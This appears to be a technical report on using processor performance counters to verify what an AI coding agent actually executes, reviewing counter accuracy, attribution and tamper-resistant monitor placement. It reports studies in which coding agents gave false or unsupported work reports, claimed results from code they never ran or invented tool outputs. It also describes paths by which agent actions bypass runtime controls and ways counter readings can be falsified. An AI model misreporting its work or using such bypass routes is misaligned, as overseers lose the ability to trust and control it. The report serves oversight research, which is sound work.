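# Hardware performance counters as an independent check on what an AI agent executes

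## Why check an AI agent from the processor?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. Developers already give agents long programming and server administration tasks, and they rarely follow each step. They learn what the agent did mostly from text, either the agent's closing summary or a log that the surrounding software keeps.

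The processor is another source of evidence. Nearly all modern processors contain performance counters, registers that count hardware events such as completed instructions or cache misses (memory accesses that the processor's fast local memory cannot serve). Programmers mostly use them to find out why a program runs slowly. They might also help check an agent, because the counts come from the execution itself and do not depend on the agent's description of it.

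### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The request goes to the harness, the software that sends text to the model, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. (Bolin uses "agent" for the harness; here the word means the model acting in the loop.) The harness adds a list of available tools and a description of the working directory to the request, then sends everything over HTTP to a server that runs the model.

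The model's reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is one action for the harness to run. Here, it is a shell command that runs the project's tests. The harness starts the command as a process on the host, the machine where the harness and its tool calls run. The host's processor executes the test program, which prints two failures. The harness appends that output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then requests separate commands to open the faulty file, edit it, and rerun the tests. A single user request can set off hundreds of these calls. The loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, such as "I fixed the date parser and all tests now pass."

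The model normally runs on accelerators in a provider's data centre, while the test program runs on the host. "What the agent executes" refers mainly to the processes on the host, since those change files and open connections. Counters in the host's processor do not register the remote computation, so they cannot show how the model produced a request or which model answered.

While a remote model is thinking, the agent's host machine is mostly idle. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks, with the model behind a remote interface. Depending on the framework, waiting for the model took about 47% to 78% of the running time, and tool execution took roughly 22% to 43%. Processor use on the host dropped to near zero during the waits and rose in short bursts when tools ran. Because these bursts have clear starts and ends, they should help anyone matching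 hardware activity to a log.

This division has exceptions. Codex's tool list includes a web search supplied by OpenAI's interface. The search presumably runs on OpenAI's side, so the host would do little more than receive the answer. If a developer runs an open-weight model on the same machine as the tools, that machine does both kinds of computation.

### Three accounts of the same action

Once the agent has finished, there are three accounts of that last test run: the model's report that all tests pass, the harness's log of the command, its arguments and the text returned, and what the processor executed, whether or not any software recorded it. The three usually agree. When they differ, hardware evidence helps with some causes and is useless for others.

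Mistaken reports are common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That sounds like a strong case for checking the hardware, but mostly it isn't. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had conceded after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 claims, or 3.8%, misreported which actions had taken place. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. All of that work really ran, and event counts from the session would have fitted the report well. (The 3.8% may be on the low side. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a command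 that never ran.)

Some mistaken reports are about what the agent executed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their actions. On tasks that asked for a new agent, the records contradicted six reports. In four of those six, the builder had never run the final version of the code, or of the part it made claims about. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

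*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that some agents stated tool results without running any tool. This happened in 0 to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. The study tested 13 models, most of them now old, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The harness caused much of the problem because it accepted an action and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the episode before the action could run.

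A counter might expose a missing execution, since a command that never ran leaves no burst of instructions. But the recorded actions exposed it more precisely, and neither of these studies needed hardware data. Hardware data also could not detect a large class of false reports. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave gemini-2.5-flash tools that returned nothing usable. The model invented or relayed a value, or gave a false excuse, in 14.10% of responses. It did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value, but never when the tool signalled an error. The tool call happens either way, so the processor's activity during the call would be the same for an honest answer and a false one.

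If the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it, reading it is the sensible way to catch a mistaken report. Hardware evidence becomes worth considering when the log may be incomplete or altered.

### Actions that never reach the log

An agent's harness records only what passes through it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to commit code to the project's history, then runs the script later. A check on tool calls detects the request to run the script but not the commit. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) describes the same gap between application logs and operating-system monitors. Application logs record what the model intended and which tool it picked, but a single shell command can bypass them. Operating-system monitors record the file writes and new processes, but not why they happened.

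In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much gets past runtime controls, which are software that checks an agent's actions as they happen. They listed 15 paths by which an action can take effect, including an HTTP call to a tool server, a direct network connection, a background process that outlives the call that started it, and a job handed to the system's scheduler. They also described eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that manages hardware and separates programs, and worked out on paper which paths each arrangement should check.

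They then tested the arrangements with a fixed set of 15 actions. The test software replayed the same actions through a real harness each time, without a model, so that differences in the outcome came from the control. The controls were mostly real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and ActPlane. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the host, and guardscope compared each control's records with the sensor's. An action counted as "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without being evaluated, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

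| Where the control sits | Paths it should check, of 15 | What happened to the 15 test actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | Checked the HTTP tool calls only |
| The same gateway, plus a block on direct outbound connections | 1 | Checked the HTTP tool calls; the block prevented two network actions |
| Gateway that carries all tool-server calls | 3 | Checked local tool calls as well |
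| Inside the harness (three variants) | 5 | Checked all seven tool calls; the other eight actions bypassed it |
| In the kernel (ActPlane) | 13 | Checked seven actions and denied one of them; eight bypassed it |

The eight actions that got past the controls inside the harness were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and access to credentials. They took effect without any policy check in every run. In principle, a control in the kernel covers 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions there, because it had no hooks for the tool calls and a known gap let one network packet through. That packet was the only action that got past both the harness and kernel controls. Toyoda and colleagues tested the two separately, but they recommend combining layers.

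The 15 test actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the "should check" column rests on analysis rather than testing. A "checked" action is one the control inspected, whether or not it decided correctly. The most useful figure would be how often working agents use the unchecked paths, but a replayed script can't measure that.

Toyoda and colleagues found that a control lower in the system can cover more paths but has less meaning to work with. A kernel record contains a file path and a process, but on its own it does not identify the tool call behind them. Performance counters are lower still. They register every kind of work on the processor but carry no file names. They might cover the path that a kernel control misses, which is a tool that runs inside the harness's own process and changes only memory. The processor still has to execute that tool's instructions, so the counts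 should change. This is an inference, and the gain would be modest. On the whole, guardscope supports the use of kernel sensors more than counters, because its own ground truth came from a kernel sensor.

### When the host itself is compromised

The argument changes if an attacker controls the kernel, a possibility that most monitors for agents exclude. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks agents' processes and files from the kernel, treats the agent framework as untrusted but trusts the kernel and the hardware. Zheng and colleagues likewise put kernel compromise outside ActPlane's scope. *ClawGuard* (2026), which monitors a machine's electromagnetic emissions, instead assumes that the kernel may be compromised. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can suppress or forge its system-call records, its audit logs and the output of its kernel monitors.

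In that situation, the harness's log and the kernel's records can both be false in the same way. But the attacker's program still has to execute instructions and access memory on the processor. This seems to be the best reason to check the hardware. However, software normally reads the counters through the kernel, which the attacker controls, so the readings are useful only if they reach the checker by a route the attacker cannot alter.

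### The proposal, and how much evidence there is for it

In this proposal, a component outside the model reads hardware event counts from the host while the agent works, matches them by time to the tool calls in the log, and tests whether the two are consistent. In the coding task, a log entry for a forty-second test run should coincide with forty seconds of processor activity, similar in amount and mix to earlier runs of the same tests. Heavy activity with no log entry would suggest unreported work, while a log entry with no activity would suggest that the work never happened or ran on another machine. Either mismatch would be a reason to investigate, but probably nothing stronger, because many harmless things also keep a processor busy.

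As of November 2026, no published system appears to use performance counters as a security monitor for a language-model agent. In the nearest work, Hong read instruction counts, cycles and cache misses from running agents, but used them to divide memory and processor time among agents sharing a host. *ClawGuard* is a security monitor for agents, but the physical signal it reads is radio emission. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for monitoring these applications after deployment. To detect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads), they would watch prompts, retrieved documents and tool output, all of which are text or data about text.

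The case for counters therefore has to rest on evidence from malware detection, the measurement of ordinary workloads, and electromagnetic monitoring. We can only infer how far those results apply to agents. A malware detector typically looks for a harmful program, but an agent may do harm with the same shell, interpreter and version-control tool that it used for legitimate work a minute earlier.

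## What do performance counters measure, and how accurately?

Each performance counter holds a single running total. After the 40-second test run in the coding task, a monitor might read totals of 180 billion completed instructions and 360 million cache misses. Their accuracy depends on how the monitoring software set up the counters, what else was running, and how many kinds of event it was set to count at once.

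### From an event to a number

A processor contains several cores, each able to run a program by itself. Each core normally has its own performance monitoring unit, the circuitry that holds and controls the counters. The unit supports many more kinds of event than it can count at once. For example, the AMD server processor used in *Adaptive Profiling via ML-Driven Hardware Counter Orchestration* (Strand, 2026) offers 223 events but has six counters.

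Intel cores have two kinds of counter. A fixed counter always tracks the same event, such as completed instructions or clock cycles. A programmable counter can track almost any event on the processor's list. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) describes three fixed and four programmable counters per core. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes three fixed and eight programmable counters, but threads running on the core at the same time split the eight, so the two descriptions roughly agree.

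To take a measurement, software writes the codes of the chosen events into the unit's control registers, which requires kernel privileges. It also selects whether to count events in ordinary programs, the kernel, or both. The hardware then counts while the program runs. Some events work only on particular counters; on two generations of Intel processor, for instance, one event concerning first-level cache misses works only on the third counter.

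The count of completed instructions, which manuals call "instructions retired", includes only instructions whose results the processor keeps. A modern processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions along that path. If the guess was wrong, it throws the results away, and the count leaves out that work.

Counts of instructions, cycles and branches mean much the same thing across processor designs, but cache and branch-prediction events depend on the design and can change or disappear in a new processor model. A monitor that learned a normal cache-miss count on one cloud machine may have to relearn it when the provider moves the agent to a machine with a different processor.

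The simplest way to collect counts is polling. Software reads the counter when a tool call starts, reads it again when the call ends, and subtracts. This gives the total for the call but doesn't show when the events happened within it.

Software can follow activity over time by requesting an interrupt after every *n* events. When the count reaches *n*, the processor briefly stops the program and a kernel routine records all the counters. In one experiment, Das and colleagues set *n* to 512,000 completed instructions. On a core that completes two billion instructions a second, this would produce nearly 4,000 readings a second.

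These interrupts take effect late, sometimes tens of instructions after the event that triggered them, according to *Hardware Performance Monitoring for the Rest of Us* (Moseley, Vachharajani and Jalby, 2011). This delay, called "skid", makes it harder to find the exact instruction that caused a cache miss, but it hardly matters when checking whether a forty-second job ran at all.

### Two ratios that describe a program

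Raw counts grow with the length of a run, so engineers often divide one by another:

- instructions per cycle = completed instructions ÷ clock cycles
- cache misses per thousand instructions = 1,000 × cache misses ÷ completed instructions

Suppose the test run took 120 billion cycles, which is forty seconds of continuous work on one core at three billion cycles a second. If it completed 180 billion instructions and had 360 million cache misses, it averaged 1.5 instructions per cycle and two cache misses per thousand instructions.

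A modern core can complete several instructions per cycle. An average well below one usually means that the core spent much of its time waiting for data from memory or recovering from mispredicted branches. A high average suggests predictable code whose data are in nearby caches. The cache-miss ratio helps separate the causes of a low average, because few misses make memory an unlikely reason. The cache level also matters. A miss in the small first-level cache may delay the core by a few cycles if the next level has the data, while a miss in the last level requires a much slower access to main memory.

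One of Strand's benchmark programs plans routes by following pointers around memory and spends much of its time waiting on cache misses. Another solves Sudoku puzzles with data that fit in the cache, so it should have fewer cache misses per thousand instructions, however long either program runs.

A monitor can tell from a change in these ratios that the kind of computation has changed, but it can't identify the program from them, because many unrelated programs have similar values. *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (2018) warns that single counter values can mislead even in ordinary performance work.

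### Branch records and processor traces

Counts also don't record the order of events. Some processors have a separate feature, the last-branch record, which keeps the addresses of the most recent jumps in a program. Moseley and colleagues describe buffers that hold 4 to 16 jumps. That is enough to show how a program reached a particular cache miss, but new jumps soon overwrite the old ones.

In processor tracing, the processor writes a compressed record of a program's branches to memory as the program runs, and software combines this record with a copy of the program's code to reconstruct the path of execution. A trace could therefore show which function ran, whereas a counter shows only that something ran. Tracing also produces far more data to store and decode, which could become a serious burden when an agent works for hours and keeps starting new programs.

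### Whose events are they?

A core runs many programs by switching between them, and the counters do not distinguish one program from another. If the test program runs for a few milliseconds and a backup job then takes over the core, the same register keeps counting. To count the test program alone, the kernel has to save the program's count each time the core switches away from it (a context switch) and restore the count when the program resumes.

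Some security tools skip this step and check which program is running only when an interrupt arrives. For example, an interrupt might arrive after every 512,000 instructions. The test program completes 200,000 instructions, the backup job completes 250,000, and then the test program completes another 62,000. The interrupt arrives while the test program is running, so the tool credits the test program with all 512,000, although the backup job completed 250,000 of them. If the interrupt had arrived during the backup job, the tool would not have counted the test program's instructions at all.

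Das and colleagues examined how nine security papers separated one program's events from those of other programs. Three filtered by program only at interrupts, and a fourth did not filter at all. Das and colleagues say this is easy to fix, and standard tools such as Linux's perf can already count events for a single process.

Programs also move between cores, and each core has its own registers. Software that subtracts one core's reading from another's can therefore produce meaningless results, such as negative event rates. Strand dealt with this by taking a new baseline each time a program resumed. The rate calculation also has to exclude time when the program was asleep.

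An agent makes attribution harder because its harness keeps launching short-lived processes. Linux can extend a count to a process's children, which should cover most shell commands. But the count would not include a job that the agent hands to the system's scheduler, one of the paths Toyoda and colleagues listed, because the scheduler launches it instead of the harness. Counting everything on the machine would include that job, but also software updates and other users' work.

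Other programs can affect a test program's counts even when each event is attributed correctly. If a neighbouring program fills a shared cache with its own data, the test program has to fetch its data again, so its miss count rises even though it executes the same instructions. Instruction counts should therefore be a steadier baseline than cache-miss counts on a busy host.

### More events than counters

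When software requests more events than there are counters, the kernel rotates them, a practice called multiplexing. Each event gets a counter for part of the time, and Linux scales up what it counted. *PipeTune* (2020), a system for tuning deep-learning jobs, gives the formula:

final count = raw count × time enabled ÷ time running

"Time enabled" is the whole period of interest, and "time running" is the part during which the event had a counter. Suppose an event had a counter for 25 of 100 milliseconds and occurred 3 million times in those 25 milliseconds. The estimate is 3 million × 100 ÷ 25, or 12 million, which is right if the event happened at a steady rate. If a burst added 8 million occurrences during the other 75 milliseconds, the true count would be 20 million and the estimate would be 40% too low. If the same burst fell inside the measured time, the estimate would be too high.

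| What happened in the 100 ms | Counted in 25 ms | Estimate | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady activity | 3 million | 12 million | 12 million | None |
| Steady activity and a burst outside the measured time | 3 million | 12 million | 20 million | 40% too low |
| Steady activity and a burst inside the measured time | 11 million | 44 million | 20 million | 120% too high |

This problem matters for the proposed monitor because, as Hong found, agents' tool calls tend to come in short bursts. Over a long command, the kernel goes through the rotation many times, so some of the errors should cancel. Few are likely to cancel in a command that lasts a tenth of a second.

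Measured errors can be large. Banerjee and colleagues compared runs in which they counted four events at a time with runs in which they multiplexed 35 events, rotating them through the counters. The multiplexed readings differed from the four-event readings by 58% on average. This figure compares separate runs of the same program, because one run can't be measured both ways, and it compares readings moment by moment, which is a harder test than comparing totals.

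Both counts in a ratio may be estimates, and each can add error. If the kernel counts instructions in one slice of time and cache misses in the next, the ratio compares two different periods. Software can avoid this by grouping the events, so that the kernel counts them together or not at all. Some predefined metrics need many counters. On one Intel processor, measuring how often the core stalls on memory or busy execution units takes 16. Adding two related metrics raises the total to 29, and Banerjee and colleagues' measurements imply an average error of about 45% for that many counters.

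*Measuring Software Performance on Linux* describes avoiding multiplexing by running the program several times and counting a different group of events each time. This works only if the program does the same thing on each run. An agent's session happens once, and repeating the request may produce different commands.

A simpler choice is to count fewer events. Intel processors have fixed counters for instructions and cycles, and their programmable counters can count a few more events, such as last-level cache misses and mispredicted branches. A monitor that counted only these events would have no multiplexing error, as long as no other software was using the counters. It would miss whatever the other few hundred events might have shown, but that is probably a good trade for checking whether a logged command did roughly the expected amount of work.

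### Attempts to reduce the error

Software can improve on the assumption of a steady rate by using known relationships between events, as Banerjee and colleagues' BayesPerf system does. In a simple processor, for example, the traffic to main memory should equal the number of last-level cache misses multiplied by the size of each fetch, plus any direct transfers by other devices. A tool that has measured all but one of these quantities can estimate the last.

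BayesPerf takes many such relationships from processor manuals. It then schedules events so that each time slice includes an event related to one measured in the previous slice. It uses these overlaps to calculate a probability distribution for every event, including those without a counter at that moment. A monitor could use the spread of the distribution to decide whether a mismatch with the log exceeds the measurement error.

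Banerjee and colleagues tested BayesPerf on 29 data-processing workloads, including web search, machine learning and database queries. On an Intel machine, the average error was 39.25% with Linux's correction and 8.06% with BayesPerf. On an IBM machine, it fell from 40.1% to 7.6%. An earlier correction method, designed for analysis after a run ends, left errors of 28% to 29% when they used it during a run.

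In ordinary software, though, the calculation made each reading take about nine times as long. Adding a circuit board with a reprogrammable chip to the server brought the extra delay below 2%. That might suit a data centre with a strong reason to measure many events, but a developer seems unlikely to install one to check a coding agent.

Strand tried to do without special hardware. His system, SACCADE, repeatedly estimates the state of all 223 events and uses the estimate to decide which ones to measure next. He recorded each test program many times, counting a few events per run, and joined the recordings into a reference trace. He could then replay the trace to test how well different methods estimated the events they had not measured.

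No method of choosing events was consistently best across Strand's six test programs. Random selection was never the best, but no alternative beat it every time. Having a language model revise the selection during the run worked no better than choosing at random. The model typically took about 66 seconds to answer, by which time some of the programs would have finished. Strand recommended a simple rotation of events combined with a moving average of past readings.

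He also tried to exploit relationships between events, as BayesPerf does, but he learned most of them from recorded data. His estimates diverged from the true values by several orders of magnitude. He suspects this happened because the method assumes smooth, bell-shaped variation, while real counts can jump sharply when a program enters a new phase.

On live hardware, SACCADE did worse than the standard Linux tool. It has to pause sampling on every core before it changes the events it counts, and waiting for that pause took 95% to 99% of the time for each change. As a result, its live readings covered only 5% to 10% of the reference timeline. In simulation, where changing events has no overhead, it beat the Linux tool on an image-processing program with steady behaviour.

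Other recent work reports the uncertainty or takes it into account. *Tintin* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2025) addresses both multiplexing and attribution. According to Strand, it adds a kernel component that schedules the events and tells programs how uncertain each count is. CounterPoint, which Strand also describes, leaves noisy counts uncorrected and tests whether, taken together, they support or contradict a stated assumption about the processor. CounterPoint's approach may be the better model for checking an agent, because the monitor would need only enough evidence to reject a false claim such as "this command ran for forty seconds", not an exact count.

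### Why identical runs give different counts

Counts can vary even when each event has its own counter. Das and colleagues call an event deterministic if its count is the same on identical runs and matches what the code should produce. Few events meet both conditions. Timers and devices interrupt the program at unpredictable moments, the kernel may place the program's data in different parts of memory, and other programs compete for the cache. Measurement tools also add variation because they start and stop counting at different points.

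To see how much of this remained on newer hardware, Das and colleagues ran 21 tiny programs on three generations of Intel processor. The programs were short enough for the researchers to work out the expected counts by hand beforehand. They ran each program 100 times on a single core and compared the counters with two software tools that follow a program instruction by instruction. The software tools matched the expected counts exactly, but the counters overcounted by at least one instruction and one branch in every program.

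Most of the excess came from page faults. A page fault happens when a program touches a block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, that the kernel has allocated but not yet supplied. Each fault added one to the instruction count. One test program should have completed 1,543 instructions, but the counter recorded 2,055. The difference of 512 was exactly the number of page faults.

The largest discrepancy went in the other direction. Intel processors have instructions that repeat a simple memory operation a specified number of times. Das and colleagues used one to store a million bytes. The software tools counted each repetition, for a total of 1,000,007 instructions. The processor counted the whole repeated operation as one instruction, and its counter read 253, almost all of it from page faults. The two counts use different definitions of an instruction, so neither is really wrong. But a program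 can move a lot of data while the processor's instruction count barely changes. The cycle count should still rise, which is a reason to watch both.

One extra instruction per page fault is trivial for most of what an agent does. The 40-second test run completed 180 billion instructions, so even a million page faults would add less than 0.001% to the count. The extra instructions become a problem when a detector relies on differences of a few instructions.

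### What the errors did to two security tools

Das and colleagues checked whether researchers had taken these problems into account. Of the 56 well-cited papers they reviewed on subjects such as performance analysis and power use, more than 45% advised against using counters, usually because counts varied between runs or events differed between processors. All 41 security papers they reviewed recommended counters. Only four acknowledged that counts vary, and none tried to correct the error.

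The comparison is slightly unfair because Das and colleagues chose the 56 papers from work that already discussed the problem, but four out of 41 is still very few. According to Das and colleagues, a variation of 1% to 5% can spoil a security detector.

They then rebuilt two kinds of detector. One looks for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of code already in memory. Each fragment is a few instructions long and ends with a "return", which normally sends the processor back to wherever the program made a call. The attacker's returns have no matching calls, so the processor keeps predicting their destinations wrongly. Wang and Backer had proposed this detector, which takes a reading after every six wrong predictions and raises an alert if the program has completed no more than 18 instructions since the last reading.

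Das and colleagues ran three published exploits 20 times each on a busy Windows machine. With counts saved properly at context switches, the detector raised 79 correct alerts and 2,019 false ones. With the common shortcut of checking the program only at interrupts, it raised 77 correct alerts and 2,078 false ones. The shortcut made little difference because the attack ends so quickly that a context switch rarely interrupts it. About 96% of the alerts were false in both versions, and Das and colleagues say the detection rule is too poor for practical use.

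They next took readings more often, which might seem likely to help. It made detection worse.

| Wrongly guessed returns between readings | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.17% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 11.67% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 9.17% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.009% |

Each reading requires an interrupt, which adds to the instruction count and arrives slightly late. Across a dozen fragments, this measurement error was enough to hide the attack. The false-positive rates are low but apply to a very large number of harmless readings, which probably explains why the earlier test produced about two thousand false alerts.

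An attacker can cause the same disturbance on purpose. Das and colleagues added code fragments that reserved a block of memory and then touched it to trigger page faults. About 20 extra counts in each window were enough to push the attack over the detector's limit. The attacker never had to touch the counters or the software that reads them, so even a perfectly protected reading can mislead if the program being observed can influence what the hardware counts. Page faults can only inflate the instruction count, though, so they would not help an attacker make a long, unlogged computation look like an idle machine.

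The other detector is meant to recognise malware, and the shortcut did matter in its case. Das and colleagues collected 313 malware samples from 2006 to 2011 and ran each for a minute in a fresh virtual machine. For comparison, they used web browsers, media players and a document reader. They recorded counts of five events every 512,000 instructions and trained standard classifiers on groups of four consecutive readings. Their score, the F-measure, combines the share of malware found with the share of alerts that were correct.

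The classifiers averaged 89% at separating malware from ordinary programs when counts were saved at context switches, and 87% when they were not. The gap was wider when the classifiers had to identify the malware family. With one common classifier, saving the counts raised the overall score by about 8 percentage points and the score for a family called delf from 62% to 94%.

Das and colleagues explain the gap with a sample from another family, Poshkill, which went through 11,735 context switches in one minute. They estimate that this left about 15% of its data contaminated or incomplete. But Poshkill's own score did not improve when they fixed the problem, because the classifier still confused it with two other families that infect files in a similar way.

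Even when the counts were handled correctly, the classifiers confused Internet Explorer with malware too often for a working product. Das and colleagues concluded that counters are too fragile to be the only evidence for these security uses. The samples were old and the test used only five events, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how present-day detectors perform. But the measurement mistakes would affect any detector that handled the counts in the same way.

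### What newer processors and tools have changed

Processors still have too few counters. Moseley and colleagues wrote that the Pentium 4, from the early 2000s, had 18 counter registers, three times as many as Strand had on his AMD server. Manufacturers keep adding events faster than counters. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that a few more registers would solve the problem, because each addition makes the processor more complex and there will always be more events to count.

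Some old faults have disappeared. Earlier processors overcounted instructions when a program first used decimal arithmetic. Das and colleagues found that newer ones do not, and BayesPerf reports the same. But the newest processor generation tested in the page-fault experiment was Skylake, from 2015, so anyone building a monitor today would have to repeat that experiment on their own hardware.

Intel and AMD both offer sampling modes that record details about individual instructions, which reduces the problem of late interrupts and makes events easier to pinpoint. Moseley and colleagues found that Intel's version covered only some events and often identified the instruction after the one responsible. These modes help most with finding slow code, and a monitor that uses only totals for each tool call doesn't need them.

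The larger change is that Linux now lets a monitoring tool load a small, checked program into the kernel and run it at every context switch. Strand used this feature, called eBPF, to read counters at high frequency and keep each program's counts separate without modifying the kernel. His whole system slowed a benchmark by about 11%, and the slowdown stayed almost the same however often he took readings. A simpler monitor that only read totals would probably cause less slowdown.

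Strand's work also gives a recent figure for repeatability. He recorded the full set of events twice for the same scientific benchmark, and the recordings differed by 2% to 3% of the average event rate. He had the server to himself, and the benchmark does the same calculation every time. An agent's test run may download packages, wait for a network service or share the host with other jobs, so its counts would vary more. The monitor would need a baseline for that normal variation, built from earlier runs of the same tests, before it could flag a difference.

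## When is a counter reading independent of the agent?

An accurate count is still a poor check on an agent if the agent can influence the number before anyone relies on it. Suppose a monitor reports that the forty-second test run completed 180 billion instructions. That figure is independent evidence only if it meets three requirements:

- Hardware origin: the processor's circuits produced the count.
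- Custody: a party outside the agent's control chose the event, read the counter and stored the result.
- Separate errors: the reading does not tend to fail in the same cases as the log and the other monitors.

Hardware origin is the easiest condition to meet, but meeting it doesn't guarantee the other two. If a harness reads a genuine hardware count and saves it in a file that the agent's commands can edit, the reading has hardware origin but no custody. If the kernel records both counts and file activity, both records may be out of the agent's reach, but a single break-in to the kernel could corrupt both.

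Even the hardware origin of a reading needs checking, because performance tools mix hardware counts with other numbers. Linux's perf can list completed instructions next to page faults, context switches and moves between cores. The Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* classes the last three as software counters, so the kernel keeps those totals itself. A multiplexed total is also partly a software estimate, since perf calculates it from the raw count and two time values the kernel reports with it. The cleanest choice is to count instructions and cycles, each on its own counter.

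### Does the model control hardware events?

One argument for trusting hardware events is that the model can't control them. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (Salvi and Wolfson, 2026) states that a language model determines the demand on the hardware, but that hardware logic alone determines whether and when certain events occur. Its main example is throttling, in which a processor slows down because it is too hot or has reached its power limit. The paper says that no application can suppress or provoke throttling.

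No instruction in an ordinary program throttles the processor directly, but the program can still affect throttling because heat and power use depend on the work it does. A program that keeps every core busy for ten minutes is more likely to cause throttling than one that pauses often.

Software has even more influence over instruction counts. Das and colleagues could work out the expected counts of their small test programs by hand, so whoever wrote those programs had in effect chosen the counts. An agent similarly affects the count whenever it picks a command. Without intending to mislead, it might search a folder with a slow script it has just written instead of a fast compiled tool, which would give the same result with a very different count.

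An electricity meter has the same limitation. A tenant who can't open the meter still decides when to run the oven. The reading can be good evidence against the tenant's claim to have been away all month, but it reveals little about what they cooked.

The agent's influence over the processor's workload weakens a counter check but doesn't make it useless. To make it look as if a test ran when it didn't, the agent would have to run another program that kept the processor busy for about as long and in a similar way. Hiding real work is harder, because its instructions have to run somewhere. Both points depend on how much computation is needed and who controls the reading, not on the hardware being beyond the model's control.

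### Why privileged software can alter a hardware count

Processor designers built performance counters for tuning software and gave the kernel full control of them. The kernel sets which event to count, whether to include its own activity, and when to start and stop. It also saves and restores each program's count at context switches. Restoring a count requires writing to the counter register, so the kernel can set the register to any value.

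A counter does not record who last changed it. A monitor normally receives only a number from the kernel, with no proof that it matches what the hardware counted. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore falsify or suppress a reading even if the processor works correctly.

A monitor can protect its earlier readings by sending each one to another machine immediately. An attacker who takes over the host at noon then can't rewrite the readings from the morning, though later readings remain suspect.

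### Five places to read the counters

A component that reads the counters could run in the harness, in a separate program on the same machine, in the kernel, in a hypervisor, or on a separate processor. A hypervisor is software beneath the operating system that runs virtual machines, also called guests, and keeps them separate. All five depend on the processor that contains the counters working as designed.

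| Reader | What an attacker must not control | What the reading lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The harness, other programs under its user account, the kernel, any hypervisor | Work that bypasses the harness |
| Program under another user account | That account, the kernel, any hypervisor | The tool call, unless the harness supplies it |
| Kernel | The kernel, any hypervisor | The tool call and its purpose |
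| Hypervisor | The hypervisor and the accounts that administer it | The names of programs inside the guest |
| Separate processor | Its own software, and everything that handles the counts on the way to it | Almost everything except the time |

The harness has the best context for a counter reading because it has the exact start and end times of each tool call, but its readings are also the least protected from tampering. A coding tool on a developer's machine usually runs commands under the developer's own account, and programs under one account can normally interfere with each other's files and processes. A counter reading from the harness is therefore mainly useful for catching honest mistakes.

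Moving the monitor to another account is an easy improvement. Linux's perf_event_paranoid setting limits what an unprivileged program may count. The default is 2, according to Sysctl Explorer's *perf_event_paranoid*, a copy of the kernel's documentation.

| Setting | What an unprivileged program may count |
|---|---|
| 2 | Events in individual processes, only while they run their own code |
| 1 | The same processes, including the kernel's work on their behalf |
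| 0 | Events across the whole machine |
| −1 | Everything, without restrictions on scope |

At the default setting, a monitor would miss the work the kernel does for a program, such as much of file copying. It also couldn't count activity across the whole machine, so it would miss a job that the agent hands to the system's scheduler. Lowering the setting would fix both problems, but it would also let every program use the counters, including the commands the agent runs.

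The better option is to have an administrator give the monitor alone a permission called CAP_PERFMON, which Linux kernel documentation recommends over an older, much broader permission. The agent's commands would then run under an ordinary account and the monitor under a separate one. This fails if the agent's commands run as root, the administrator account, because root bypasses these checks and can also stop or change the monitor.

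A monitor in the kernel doesn't depend on a separate program staying intact. It can identify which process was running and combine the counts with file and network activity. But root can usually change the kernel, for example by loading new code into it, so the gain over running the monitor under a separate account may be small unless the owner also restricts root. The kernel also doesn't record which tool call a process belongs to, as Toyoda and colleagues found with kernel controls.

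### Reading from beneath the operating system

A hypervisor can keep counting correctly even if an attacker controls the guest's kernel, so it is the first position in the list that addresses the worry about a compromised operating system. It can assign counts to a virtual processor, but normally not to the individual programs the guest runs on it. The test run, a software update and a backup job would all go into one total. Giving each agent its own virtual machine, with little else in it, would help a great deal.

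The hypervisor and the guest also need the same counters. Shukla and Das, in *Hardware-Assisted PMU Virtualization*, describe three ways for KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, to deal with this. (Both work on AMD processors, and this is a different Das from the one who led the 2019 study.)

In the oldest method, KVM intercepts the guest's attempts to use the counters and imitates the result, while host and guest share the hardware. In the "mediated" method, KVM stops the host's counting before the guest runs, saves the host's settings and loads the guest's. It reverses this when the guest stops. The guest can use the hardware directly, but the host counts nothing while the guest runs, which is when an operator monitoring the guest needs the count. An operator who wants to check an agent from outside its virtual machine should therefore probably not give the guest access to the counters.

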